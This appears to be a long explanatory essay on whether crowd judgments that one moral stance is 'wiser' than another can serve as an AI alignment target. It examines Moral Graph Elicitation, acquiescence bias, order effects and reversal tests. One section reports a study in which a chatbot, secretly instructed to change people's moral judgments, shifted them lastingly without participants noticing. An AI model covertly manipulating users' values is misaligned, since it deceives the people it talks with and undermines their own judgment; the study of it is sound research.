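# How reliable are crowd judgments that one moral stance is wiser than another

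## What a "wiser" judgment is and how it becomes a target for AI

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people intend or value. Some alignment researchers want the public, not just the staff of AI companies, to set the standard, and a few have asked ordinary people which of two moral stances is wiser. A moral stance here is a description of what to attend to or uphold in a certain kind of situation. For example, one stance is "When a child refuses to work, look for what already interests the child", and another is "When a child refuses to work, teach the child to keep to a routine". Someone who says that the first is wiser than the second when advising a parent has made a "wiser" judgment.

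Many such judgments together can form an alignment target, which *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective for training a model. The paper's method, Moral Graph Elicitation, is the main attempt to build such a target. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, developed it with a grant from OpenAI and tried it on 500 Americans in 2023. The target doesn't deserve trust if people would answer differently a week later, or would reverse their answers when a question is reworded, because developers would then be training a model on accidents of when and how the questions were asked.

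### Why "wiser" and not "preferred"

Developers usually bring human judgment into a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid workers see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks, and then train the language model to score well with it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a recorded preference doesn't show where it came from. Somebody who puts career before relationships may be following an ambition or giving in to social pressure, and the choice looks the same either way. Preference data also mixes addictions and passing fads with the things a person would stand by on reflection.

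A question about wisdom is supposed to filter some of this out. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, an August 2023 design from the Meaning Alignment Institute, proposes that participants look for the wisest response a model could give, which may not be the one they like best or the one that helps their political side. The organisers give two reasons for consulting the public. The first is that millions of people will not accept a model that sometimes refuses or pushes back if a small team at one company has decided what counts as wise. The second is that a short list of principles cannot cover all the situations in which people use these models, so they think the guidance would have to be as detailed as case law.

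Klingefjord and colleagues decided against letting people vote for the stances they already held, because people's values improve as they meet new situations, and a vote or an average would settle on the middle of the range and lose whatever a minority had learned. In their abortion scenario, women who had considered an abortion might know something that most participants did not. A participant who has never been in that position cannot come up with these women's stance but may recognise it as an improvement on their own.

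People are the best authorities on what they prefer, but they can be wrong about which moral stance is wiser, and they may have lived by neither of the stances they are comparing. A preference that changes within a few days may reflect a real change of taste, but a change in someone's judgment of what is wiser is harder to justify if they have learned nothing in the meantime.

### From an interview to a values card

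A participant in Moral Graph Elicitation first chooses one of three requests that someone might send to ChatGPT. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to get a 10-year-old off the computer and back to his homework, and a third user asks for a description of the weapons that the January 6th rioters used. A GPT-4 chatbot then asks the participant what ChatGPT should take into account in its reply.

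Many people open with a rule or a slogan, and the chatbot asks questions to find the value behind it. It may ask about a time the participant faced a similar choice, the good thing the rule protects, or someone the participant admires for living by it. Each question is meant to bring out what that person paid attention to. The approach comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of choosing a restaurant for meeting a dear friend. A person checks that the place is open and that it is intimate enough for the conversation they hope to have, but only the second check reflects something they cherish.

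The chatbot writes up the result as a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Most of the card's meaning is in the list. "Honesty" might mean showing how strong one's evidence is, choosing words that the listener cannot misread, or saying only what one fully stands behind, and each of these would become a different card. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied, and 97% of them arrived at a card.

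One published transcript shows how loosely a value card can match a participant's view. The participant starts from the position that abortion is murder. After several questions, the chatbot offers a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant objects that this would mean encouraging people to follow false religions, and accepts the card only for fellow Christians. The chatbot then thanks the participant for submitting the value, but the transcript doesn't show that the restriction was added to the card. People who later compare this card with others may therefore be judging something different from what the participant meant.

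Cards that express the same stance are also merged. Before a new card enters the collection, software looks for existing cards with a similar list, and a language model checks whether any of them is the same stance. The stated criteria are strict: people following either list would attend to exactly the same things, the two cards have about the same level of detail, and the people behind them would regard any remaining difference as an oversight. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the older card and reports how well it fits. In the trial, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. These merges matter because a vote on a card counts as a vote on what everyone behind it meant.

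Participants also looked at six cards that the software had selected as similar to their own and picked those that would be wise to apply in their scenario. They chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the other two scenarios 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take the similar rates as evidence that the stances carry over to new situations. The rates could equally mean that participants did not distinguish much between such similar cards.

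### From two cards to an arrow

Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" for one person and one context. A person considers stance A wiser than stance B in a context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. A can make B unnecessary by bringing out what really mattered about B, an idea from Taylor, or by balancing B against something else important, an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, honesty and tact often conflict, and a stance of respect for the listener can explain when each should come first. This definition does not require settling which moral theory is true, because a step from B to A is an improvement in the view of the person who takes it.

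The worked example comes from the parenting scenario, in a context where motivation is the problem. One card, "Inspiring Discipline", lists role models, strategies for instilling discipline and the sense of achievement that follows disciplined action. The other, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when someone's eyes light up and chances to guide them towards their passions. GPT-4 first describes both stances as ultimately about achievement and personal growth. It then writes that a person moving from discipline to curiosity would have understood that curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone, and sets out how the items on the old list would change. It turns these notes into a short first-person story. The narrator used to push through routines and felt exhausted, then got talking with a friend about astronomy and ended up reading about it for hours without having to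 force it.

The participant reads the story beside the two cards and judges whether the person in it became wiser, not which card is more appealing. In the 2024 account, the participant can answer yes, no or not sure. Each participant judges three stories, which the software picks for their closeness to the participant's own concerns. Participants agreed that the move from discipline to curiosity was a gain. They judged neither curiosity nor another stance, fostering a healthy family environment, to be wiser than the other. Klingefjord and colleagues call a move between those two a shift in focus, because the person turns to a different good rather than coming to understand the same one better.

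A participant's answer can differ from what the definition requires. The definition depends on whether the person still needs discipline. A participant might say yes to the story because the narrator seems happier, and still think that a boy with arithmetic to finish needs some discipline as well. The story is about a fascination with astronomy, so it does not raise that case. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the format cannot guarantee that participants use "wiser" in the intended sense, and that a convincing story might sway them.

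When enough participants agree about a pair of cards, the organisers draw an arrow, called an edge, from the less wise card to the wiser one and attach the context. The cards and arrows together make up the moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues write it as *G* = (*S*, *C*, *U*, *V*, *E*), for scenarios, contexts, users, values (their word for stances) and edges. Elicitation is a function from (*S*, *U*) to (*C*, *V*, *E*), meaning that the organisers supply the scenarios and the people, and the process produces the contexts, values and edges.

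The 2024 rule requires agreement from a majority of the participants who judged the pair. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, from October 2023, describes a stricter rule. Participants can answer that the move is a gain in wisdom, a loss, or a change to an unrelated or parallel concern, or that they are unsure. The organisers discard a pair if a substantial minority thinks the arrow should point the other way, or if the answers have high entropy, meaning they are spread widely over the four options.

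The standard formula for entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that option *i* receives. With four options, it runs from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 2, when each option gets a quarter. Suppose that 20 people judge a pair. If 17 call the move a gain and the other options get one vote each, *H* is about 0.85. If 8 call it a gain and the others get four votes each, *H* is about 1.92, close to the maximum, and the organisers would presumably drop the pair. They leave the exact thresholds to their published code. The two rules can give different results. For example, a pair that splits 11 to 9 between gain and loss has a majority, but nine out of 20 is surely a substantial minority.

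The Meaning Alignment Institute's August 2023 design also proposed deleting edges that form a loop and leaving the dispute to some other procedure. If the crowd judges A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A, its judgments don't identify the wisest of the three. The institute expected such loops where groups were defending their interests and had stopped asking what was wise. The October report repeats the policy of including no edge where people disagree about the direction or where a loop would form.

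This is sensible for a target that should contain only what people agree on. But nobody can tell from the finished graph how much the public agrees, because the organisers have removed the disagreements.

Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, a formula first used to rank web pages, to find the winning stances for each context. A developer could then ask people, or another model, to rate possible responses by how well they follow the winning stances, and train on the ratings. Klingefjord and colleagues did not do this in their 2024 paper.

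### The trial and its results

The organisers recruited 500 participants through Prolific, an online panel, to match the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 stances and 100 edges.

Those figures imply a thin network. With three stories each, 500 people could give at most 1,500 judgments, an average of 15 per edge, and fewer after subtracting the judgments on pairs that produced no edge. The 85 stances form 3,570 possible pairs, so the edges cover less than 3% of them, and most pairs cannot have been shown to anyone.

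The organisers' two accounts differ on how much disagreement they removed. In October 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute counted 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider, and dropped 2 of them (2.8%) because participants disputed the direction. In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues put the omitted conflicts at about 4%, and their graph has more edges than the first report had candidates. They do not explain the change, so the thresholds or the way of counting may have differed. Both percentages are low, but they refer to a favourable selection of pairs. A language model had first grouped together stances that could plausibly be better and worse versions of each other, and participants judged only pairs for which it had written a story of improvement. The rate of dispute among pairs drawn at random could be much higher.

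Klingefjord and colleagues found one small cycle and ignored its edges when they aggregated the graph. Finding only one cycle proves little, because the network has so few connections.

The organisers emphasise agreement across party lines. They searched the data for cases in which a Republican had voted for one stance, a Democrat had voted for another, and both had judged a third to be wiser than their own, and they found many. This is somewhat encouraging, but some such cases would occur by chance among several hundred people, so we would need to compare their number with the number expected by chance to know how much they mean.

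After the process, participants saw their own stance with two neighbours from the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their stance had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues treat the same 89% as people endorsing the winning stance ahead of their own. The question doesn't support that stronger claim, because someone can think the result is fair and still prefer their own stance. The institute pointed out in 2023 that participants were judging only the process and had not used a model trained on its results. The 89% figure also doesn't measure whether the same 500 people would draw the same arrows a month later.

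### What has come of it since

In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were training a model on a new, larger moral graph, but no larger graph built from people's votes seems to have appeared. *Research Applications*, an undated list of the Meaning Alignment Institute's projects, describes the larger graph as "synthetic" and made for training an open model. In *Wise AI*, an application for a grant towards this work, Klingefjord planned to generate the data artificially and use crowd workers only to evaluate the finished model. The final report on the grant contains no results. The Institute released a model, *WiseLLama-8B*, in 2024, but it was trained on synthetic conversations in which a chain of prompts, rather than a crowd, picked out what deserved attention.

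In December 2025 Edelman and colleagues still cited the 500-person trial and listed as an open question whether the method can scale to larger and more diverse populations. The Meaning Alignment Institute had not announced a second crowd-made graph in its posts up to February 2026. The case for "wiser" judgments as a target therefore rests on one run with three scenarios in one country.

Other alignment methods also learn from people's comparisons, so the same problem matters for them. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, list projects on whom an automated vehicle should spare, who should receive a kidney, how to divide food among food banks and how a language model should respond to a prompt. In one of these, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers trained language models on 3,960 examples of human decisions about patients, and the models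 became substantially better at predicting such decisions. Flanigan and Si warn that a person torn between two strong priorities, such as saving a thousand strangers or their own mother, may answer a forced comparison arbitrarily. People in these tasks judge what to do or which output they prefer, not which stance is wiser, so the findings apply to Moral Graph Elicitation only by analogy.

### What it would take to rely on such judgments

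Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when it is repeated with only irrelevant conditions changed. A bathroom scale is reliable if it shows the same weight when a person steps off and straight back on. For a "wiser" judgment, the irrelevant conditions include the day of the week, the order in which the two cards appear, and any wording change that keeps the question's meaning.

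Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Schoolchildren's shoe size, for example, gives the same result when measured twice, and it even rises with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it is not a test of reading. Similarly, a crowd might agree month after month on which of two stances sounds kinder or more modern, and the organisers would then have a reliable measure of something other than wisdom. Validity still requires a fair amount of reliability, because random answers cannot be a good measure of anything.

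Transitivity means that if A is wiser than B, and B is wiser than C, then A is wiser than C. Height is transitive, so if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, we know Anna is taller than Carla without comparing them directly. Football results are not transitive, since one team can beat a second, and the second beat a third, yet the first can lose to the third. Moral Graph Elicitation relies on transitivity to let votes build on one another. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's illustration, Alice thinks Betty's stance is wiser than hers, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, so the organisers might count Alice as a supporter of Carla's stance, which she has never compared with her own. Klingefjord and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume some transitivity, that it seems to hold for at least one step, and that it needs more research.

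Klingefjord and colleagues did not design their trial to check these properties. They report no test in which the same people judge the same pair twice, and no test that reverses the direction, comparing answers to a story that moves from discipline to curiosity with answers to one that moves from curiosity to discipline.

Before training a model on that one arrow, a developer would need to know whether participants would still side with curiosity after an equally persuasive story in favour of discipline, or after no story at all. The developer would also need to know whether the two stances would rank in the same order if people rated each on its own, and whether the same people would give the same answer next month. For the whole graph, the questions are whether the judgments fit a single scale or form cycles, how many judgments it takes before the order stops depending on who took part,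 and whether another formula applied to the same votes would rank a different stance first. It also matters whether participants who say that the narrator became wiser mean that she no longer needs discipline, or only that they like her better now.

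## Putting the question: direction, story and answer options

When participants in the 2023 trial judged the move from discipline to curiosity, they saw the discipline card on the left, the curiosity card on the right, and a story about someone who had moved from the first to the second. The organisers could instead have asked which stance is wiser, left out the story, reversed its direction, or offered other answer options. Any of these changes might have altered the result even if participants' views of discipline and curiosity stayed the same.

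### What the organisers have to decide

A one-way question ("did this person become wiser?") fits the trial's definition of "wiser", which is about a person moving from one stance to another. It also lets a participant reject the move without endorsing the opposite one. A forced choice ("which of these is wiser when a child lacks motivation?") treats the two cards alike, and a participant can't answer it by simply agreeing. But it implies that one of the stances must be wiser, and it makes it easy for participants to pick the card they like better.

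The argument for including a story is that people need to see the reasoning before they can judge whether a change is a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues think participants find the comparison hard because "wiser" has a specific meaning in the study, but they report that people could make it once a story showed someone moving from one value to the other. They liken this to deliberative democracy, in which citizens hear one another's reasons before they vote. The argument is fair, because the two cards only list things to attend to and don't explain how curiosity could serve the same purpose as discipline. In the survey after the trial, 70.3% of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, although that question covered the whole process and not just the stories.

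A story explaining why curiosity is better than discipline informs participants but also presses them to choose curiosity. Participants who read only that story know more than those who read none, but their judgments are not obviously more trustworthy. Organisers could show no story, which leaves participants less informed but under less pressure, or show two stories, one in each direction, which would require more reading.

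To randomise the order properly in a one-way question, the organisers would have to randomise the direction of the story as well as the position of the cards. Software can easily swap the cards at random, although a fixed order makes a story of change easier to follow. But swapping them on the screen does not change which stance the narrator ends up with, and that stance is always the candidate for the wiser one.

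The answer options also matter, because a "no" is ambiguous when the only choices are "yes", "no" and "not sure". One participant may mean that the narrator has become less wise, and another that curiosity and discipline are different concerns that do not compete. The four options in the Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report separate these two meanings, so they are better for finding out why a pair has no arrow.

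### The tendency to say yes

Some people agree with any statement in a survey, particularly if they are unsure or not paying attention. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias and measure it by giving one random group a statement and another its opposite. If wording made no difference, the share who accept "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" would equal the share who reject "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump".

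In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) reanalysed an experiment of this kind from December 2020 and repeated it in August 2025 on two online panels. They counted "not sure" as half an agreement. The positive wording raised apparent belief in a claim by 14.7 percentage points in the original data, by 11.7 points in the repeat on the same platform (2,193 respondents), and by 4.9 points on a better panel (3,036 respondents). Cruz and colleagues attribute much of the bias on the weaker platform to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, and they found attention checks did not fully solve the problem.

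These were true-or-false questions about political news, so the figures don't apply directly to judgments of wisdom. The trial also used Prolific, a panel that was not part of the comparison. Still, the tendency is likely to appear in judgments of wisdom too, because "yes" is the agreeable answer when someone asks whether the narrator became wiser, and thinking of a reason for "no" takes some effort.

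Cruz and colleagues found that, on the better panel, wording had the strongest effect when participants could answer "not sure", even though that option spares people with no opinion from guessing. They recommend avoiding agree-or-disagree questions where possible and instead showing both versions of a claim and asking which is more likely to be true. If an agree-or-disagree question is necessary, they advise assigning the two wordings at random. For moral stances, the first recommendation amounts to a forced choice, and the second to telling half the participants the story in reverse.

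### What comes first

The best evidence that order affects moral judgment comes from trolley problems, in which someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle at the cost of one life. In the Switch case, the person diverts the vehicle onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the Push case, the person pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into the vehicle's path. Most people judge pushing to be worse. If moral judgments depended only on the cases, the order in which people read them would not affect their answers.

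The order in which people see moral scenarios affects their judgments, and training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent this. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found order effects of similar size in all three. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then looked for conditions under which expertise would reduce these effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was either Push or Drop, in which a lever drops the victim into the path of the vehicle.

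Switch received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so people rated the same action as slightly good or slightly bad depending on what they had just read. The effect size was 0.62, meaning that the averages differed by 0.62 times the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Order mattered less for Drop (4.8 when first and 4.3 when second, an effect size of 0.31) and least for Push (5.5 and 5.2, an effect size of 0.18).

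The order also changed how people compared the cases, which is closer to the kind of judgment a moral graph uses. When Switch came first, 24% of respondents rated Switch and Push the same, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Switch and Drop, the shares were 46% and 70%. People who have just condemned the push seem to judge the switch more harshly as a result, whereas people who have accepted the switch do not become nearly as tolerant of pushing.

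Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half of the participants to reflect, consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on trolley problems or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% did when it came second. This shift was larger than among the other philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

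The same participants answered questions about a disaster in which one programme would save some people for sure and another was a gamble that would save either everyone or no one. When the first question described the outcomes as deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when it described the same outcomes as lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. A values card can also describe one concern in different ways, for instance as giving a child structure or as imposing a routine, but the trial doesn't show how much such wording mattered.

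The evidence on general moral principles is more mixed. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the cases in one order and 46% after seeing them in the other. The 2015 study did not reproduce this difference among philosophers (59% and 62%). A values card is more general than a trolley case and more specific than that doctrine, so it isn't clear which of these results is the better guide.

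The results of these experiments apply most directly to the order of questions, since nobody in them compared two cards on one screen. Each participant in the trial judged three stories, and a story about a harsh parent could affect the answer to the next one. Shuffling the stories separately for each participant stops this influence from always favouring the same stance, though it can still affect individual answers. Organisers could separately test whether the left or right card has an advantage by swapping the cards for a random half of participants. Telling participants to think carefully does not replace either precaution.

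### Persuasion by a fluent text

The trial's stories were designed to persuade, because GPT-4 was instructed to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. This raises the question of how far a language model can change someone's moral judgment.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested this with 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. They read about immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, and rated on nine-point scales how immoral each act was and how severely the person should be punished. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to change their moral judgment, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5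 for immorality, and for strictness if the rating was below 5. At exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. Participants spoke and the chatbot replied in text. Participants rated the scenarios again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them rated them again about two weeks later.

The chatbot raised some ratings and lowered others. Among the 26 participants with follow-up data who had some ratings below 5, the average for those scenarios rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the conversation (effect size 1.58) and was 4.67 two weeks later. In scenarios where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average among all 47 participants fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81 (effect sizes 0.83 and 1.05). Ratings did not change significantly after the neutral conversations.

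These effects are large by the usual convention, though the shift towards leniency was only about half a point on a nine-point scale. The chatbot may not have caused all of the change, because unusually low ratings tend to rise when people rate again and unusually high ones tend to fall (regression to the mean). The chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would have drifted anyway. The neutral condition averaged high and low ratings together, so upward and downward drift could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but randomly assigning the direction of persuasion would have been more convincing.

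Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and equally convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. That conclusion goes a little far, because participants seem to have rated the chatbots without being asked directly whether they suspected anything. Still, the ratings suggest that organisers can't rule out persuasion by asking participants whether a story seemed pushy. The change also persisted, so people who give the same answer two weeks later may only be showing that the story's influence has lasted.

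The chatbot had less influence on the ratings for punishment. They shifted modestly overall right after the conversation, but the shift had disappeared two weeks later. So a person may come to call an act less immoral and still want much the same punishment for it. Similarly, someone might agree that the narrator became wiser without wanting an AI system to advise parents any differently.

The trial's stories may well have had smaller effects than a conversation with a chatbot, which can respond to objections. But the participants in Hong Kong were judging familiar kinds of wrongdoing, whereas someone who has never compared curiosity with discipline may have no settled view to defend, and so may be easier to persuade. It is hard to say which difference matters more without testing the stories themselves.

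Klingefjord and colleagues warn that their stories depend on GPT-4's ability to write plausible transitions and are therefore "susceptible to model bias". They suggest replacing the stories with real accounts of change from participants' own conversations. That would reduce the model's influence over the content, but a real account can be just as one-sided. A parent who gave up on routines could provide one account, and a parent who tried following the child's interests and then went back to routines could provide the opposite one.

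The problem will grow if AI systems take over more of the moral reasoning. The Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that a far more capable AI could one day propose new stances and arrows for people to check. One of its conditions is that the AI must not be able to produce good-sounding reasoning for arbitrary transitions. Organisers can test whether current models meet this condition by having a model write a story for the reverse transition and seeing whether people accept that story too.

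### The reversal test

The test splits participants at random into two halves. One reads a story in which the narrator moves from stance A to stance B, and the other reads a story of similar length and quality in which the narrator moves from B to A. Every participant then says whether the narrator became wiser.

Suppose that 70% say yes to the story from A to B. Under the trial's majority rule, the organisers would draw an arrow to B. Suppose also that 55% would say yes to the story from B to A. If the organisers had used only that story, they would have drawn the arrow the other way. The percentages add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of this crowd would say yes to whichever story they were given. That is hard to reconcile with the trial's definition of "wiser", because each stance would have to make the other unnecessary. This is only possible if the two stances are much the same, in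 which case the organisers should have merged the cards.

To separate the pull towards yes from the preference for B, we can use log-odds. The odds of a yes are the share who say yes divided by the share who do not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The model has two parts:

log-odds of yes to the story from A to B = *b* + *d*

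log-odds of yes to the story from B to A = *b* − *d*

Here *b* is the pull towards yes, regardless of direction, and *d* is the crowd's leaning towards B. The log-odds are ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.847 for the first story and ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.201 for the second. Half their sum gives *b* ≈ 0.52, and half their difference gives *d* ≈ 0.32. Without the pull towards yes, the log-odds in favour of B would be 0.32, so the underlying preference for B is *e*^0.32 / (1 + *e*^0.32), or about 58% rather than 70%.

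A cruder calculation gives almost the same answer. If we count everyone who doesn't say yes to the second story as favouring B, 70% favour B in one version and 45% in the other, for an average of 57.5%. The gap between the versions is 25 percentage points, compared with about 5 to 15 in the surveys by Cruz and colleagues. A gap that large in a real trial would suggest that the stories were adding to the ordinary tendency to say yes.

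The table applies the model to this case and to three other invented results.

| Yes to A→B | Yes to B→A | *b* | *d* | Modelled preference for B | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 55% | 0.52 | 0.32 | 58% | Weak preference for B and a strong pull towards yes |
| 60% | 65% | 0.51 | −0.11 | 47% | Slight leaning towards A, although a majority accepts the move to B |
| 80% | 25% | 0.14 | 1.24 | 78% | Clear preference for B |
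| 20% | 18% | −1.45 | 0.07 | 52% | Most people think that neither stance replaces the other |

The second row is the most worrying for a method that tells the story in only one direction. A majority accepts the move to B, so the organisers draw an arrow to B, but the crowd leans slightly towards A. In the last row, the 52% means very little, because most participants do not seem to think that either stance makes the other unnecessary. Organisers should look at the two yes rates before they convert them into a preference.

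The model assumes that the pull towards yes is equally strong in both directions. That is reasonable for acquiescence and for any advantage a stance gets from coming last in the story or being on the right-hand card, but less reasonable for the quality of the writing. If GPT-4 writes a charming story about discovering curiosity and a dull one about discovering discipline, some of that difference is included in *d* and looks like a preference for curiosity. The reversal test alone cannot detect this bias. Organisers could commission several stories in each direction from different models and human writers, and check whether *d* stays about the same. They could also show another group the two cards without a story. If B wins only when there is a story, either the story gave people a reason they needed or it swayed them without giving a good reason, and organisers would have to ask further questions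 to tell which.

A more practical difficulty is that this method requires many answers. With 100 participants for each direction, the 95% confidence interval around the 58% runs from about 51% to 65%, which is barely enough to say that the crowd prefers B. The trial averaged at most 15 judgments per arrow. If those were divided between two directions, the interval would run from roughly 32% to 80%.

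Organisers with a limited budget could reverse the story for a random sample of pairs, assign plenty of participants to those pairs, and estimate a typical *b*. If it were 0.52, more than 63% of participants would have to say yes to a one-way story before the result suggested that the crowd preferred the stance at the end of the story. This is only a rough correction, because some stories are surely more persuasive than others. But it would be better than using 50% as the dividing line, which is correct only if *b* is zero.

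The trial may already contain a little evidence of this kind. The Meaning Alignment Institute describes the two arrows it dropped because of disagreement as "bidirectional". This could mean participants read stories in both directions for those pairs, or only that their votes were split. The institute has published its data, so someone could check which is true.

### When people are undecided or think neither stance is wiser

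A forced choice avoids the pull towards yes, but it also makes participants pick a card when they have no view or have decided that neither stance is wiser. If these participants picked at random, their votes would cancel out, and the leading stance would stay in front by a smaller margin.

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested this idea with decisions about who should receive a kidney. Participants saw 15 pairs of hypothetical patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. A group of 60 people had to choose one patient each time, while a group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin. In the first group, the more popular patients received 751 votes and the less popular ones 149. In the second group, they received 581 and 74 votes, and participants chose to flip a coin 275 times.

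Measured support for the more popular patients therefore depends on how the survey handles indecision. It is 83% if everyone must choose, 89% if people may flip a coin and the researchers leave those responses out, and 77% if the researchers count each coin flip as half a vote for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both the hypothesis that undecided people can be left out and the hypothesis that they split evenly (*p* < 0.01 for each). An organiser who required 80% agreement for an arrow would draw it under the first two methods but not the third.

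The figures also show roughly how undecided people vote when they have to choose. About 30% of the responses in the second group were coin flips. If the first group contained the same share of undecided responses, about 266 of its 900 votes came from people who would rather not have chosen. Subtracting the votes that decided participants would have cast leaves about 189 for the more popular patients and 77 for the less popular ones, so about 71% of the reluctant votes went to the more popular patient. This assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike, which is plausible but not certain with about 60 people in each. Arbitrary answers can still lean in one direction, which qualifies Flanigan and Si's worry that torn people may answer arbitrarily.

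One reason may be that people who have to choose look for any difference they can use. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants overwhelmingly chose the patient who drank less when they had to pick one, but most flipped a coin when that was allowed. A forced choice can turn a difference that people consider unimportant into what looks like a strong moral preference. In a comparison of stances, this difference could be a warmer title or one more item on a card's list.

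People can be undecided for different reasons. In a second survey, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to the choices of 106 people who had used the coin at least once. For 29 of them, the best fit was a model in which people hesitate because the options are nearly equal in value. For 22, it was a model in which they hesitate because both options are attractive, and for 30 it was a neural network, which doesn't show why people hesitate. The second kind of hesitation seems especially likely with values cards, since each card describes something that at least one participant cherishes. But the overall rate of indecision could be quite different. A coin flip gives two patients an equal chance and spares the participant responsibility for the result, and neither motive obviously applies when someone is comparing curiosity with discipline.

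Ruth Chang, one of the philosophers behind the trial's definition of "wiser", argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Someone might judge "Igniting Curiosity" and the trial's stance about a healthy family environment to be equally wise. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the curiosity card would make it the wiser one. If the person still says that neither is wiser after an editor improves the card, the two were not equal. They may be on a par, with strengths too different for a small improvement to settle the matter.

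The two patients with three and four drinks look a bit like this case, because most people chose the coin even though one patient had a slight advantage. But participants may also have thought that one drink makes no difference, or that a coin was fairer. To distinguish ties from parity among values cards, researchers would need to improve one card in a way that participants recognise as real, then ask whether it beats the other.

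Organisers can ask in two steps to keep the advantages of a forced choice without hiding indecision. The first question would offer A, B, "neither is wiser", "they concern different things" and "I don't know". Anyone who picks one of the last three would then say which way they lean, if at all. The first answers show how many people have a view, and the second show how much the result would change if the others had to choose. Organisers should keep the two sets of answers separate, because a lean is weaker evidence than a judgment.

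The moral graph needs the same distinction. A missing arrow can mean that participants found neither stance wiser, as with curiosity and a healthy family environment, or that nobody compared the two. A developer who wants to let a model use its own discretion between two good stances would need the graph to mark which pairs people had compared without finding either stance wiser.

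## Checking whether the ranking survives a change of format

Participants in Moral Graph Elicitation always judge two stances together. If people really think curiosity is wiser than discipline, the same order should appear when one group rates only the curiosity card and another group rates only the discipline card. But psychologists have known for more than fifty years that people's order of preference can reverse when only the format of the question changes, which they call a preference reversal. In a moral graph, this would mean that the direction of an arrow was determined by the question format rather than by the public's views.

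### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of bets in which both bets were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose one bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each.

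The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they later asked a higher price for the riskier one. When they chose the riskier bet, they later asked more for the safer one only 6% of the time. Random mistakes could not have produced this difference. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which each student has one true preference and sometimes misreports it, but no error rate fitted the data.

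They think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs, the size of the possible win affected only the prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only the choices.

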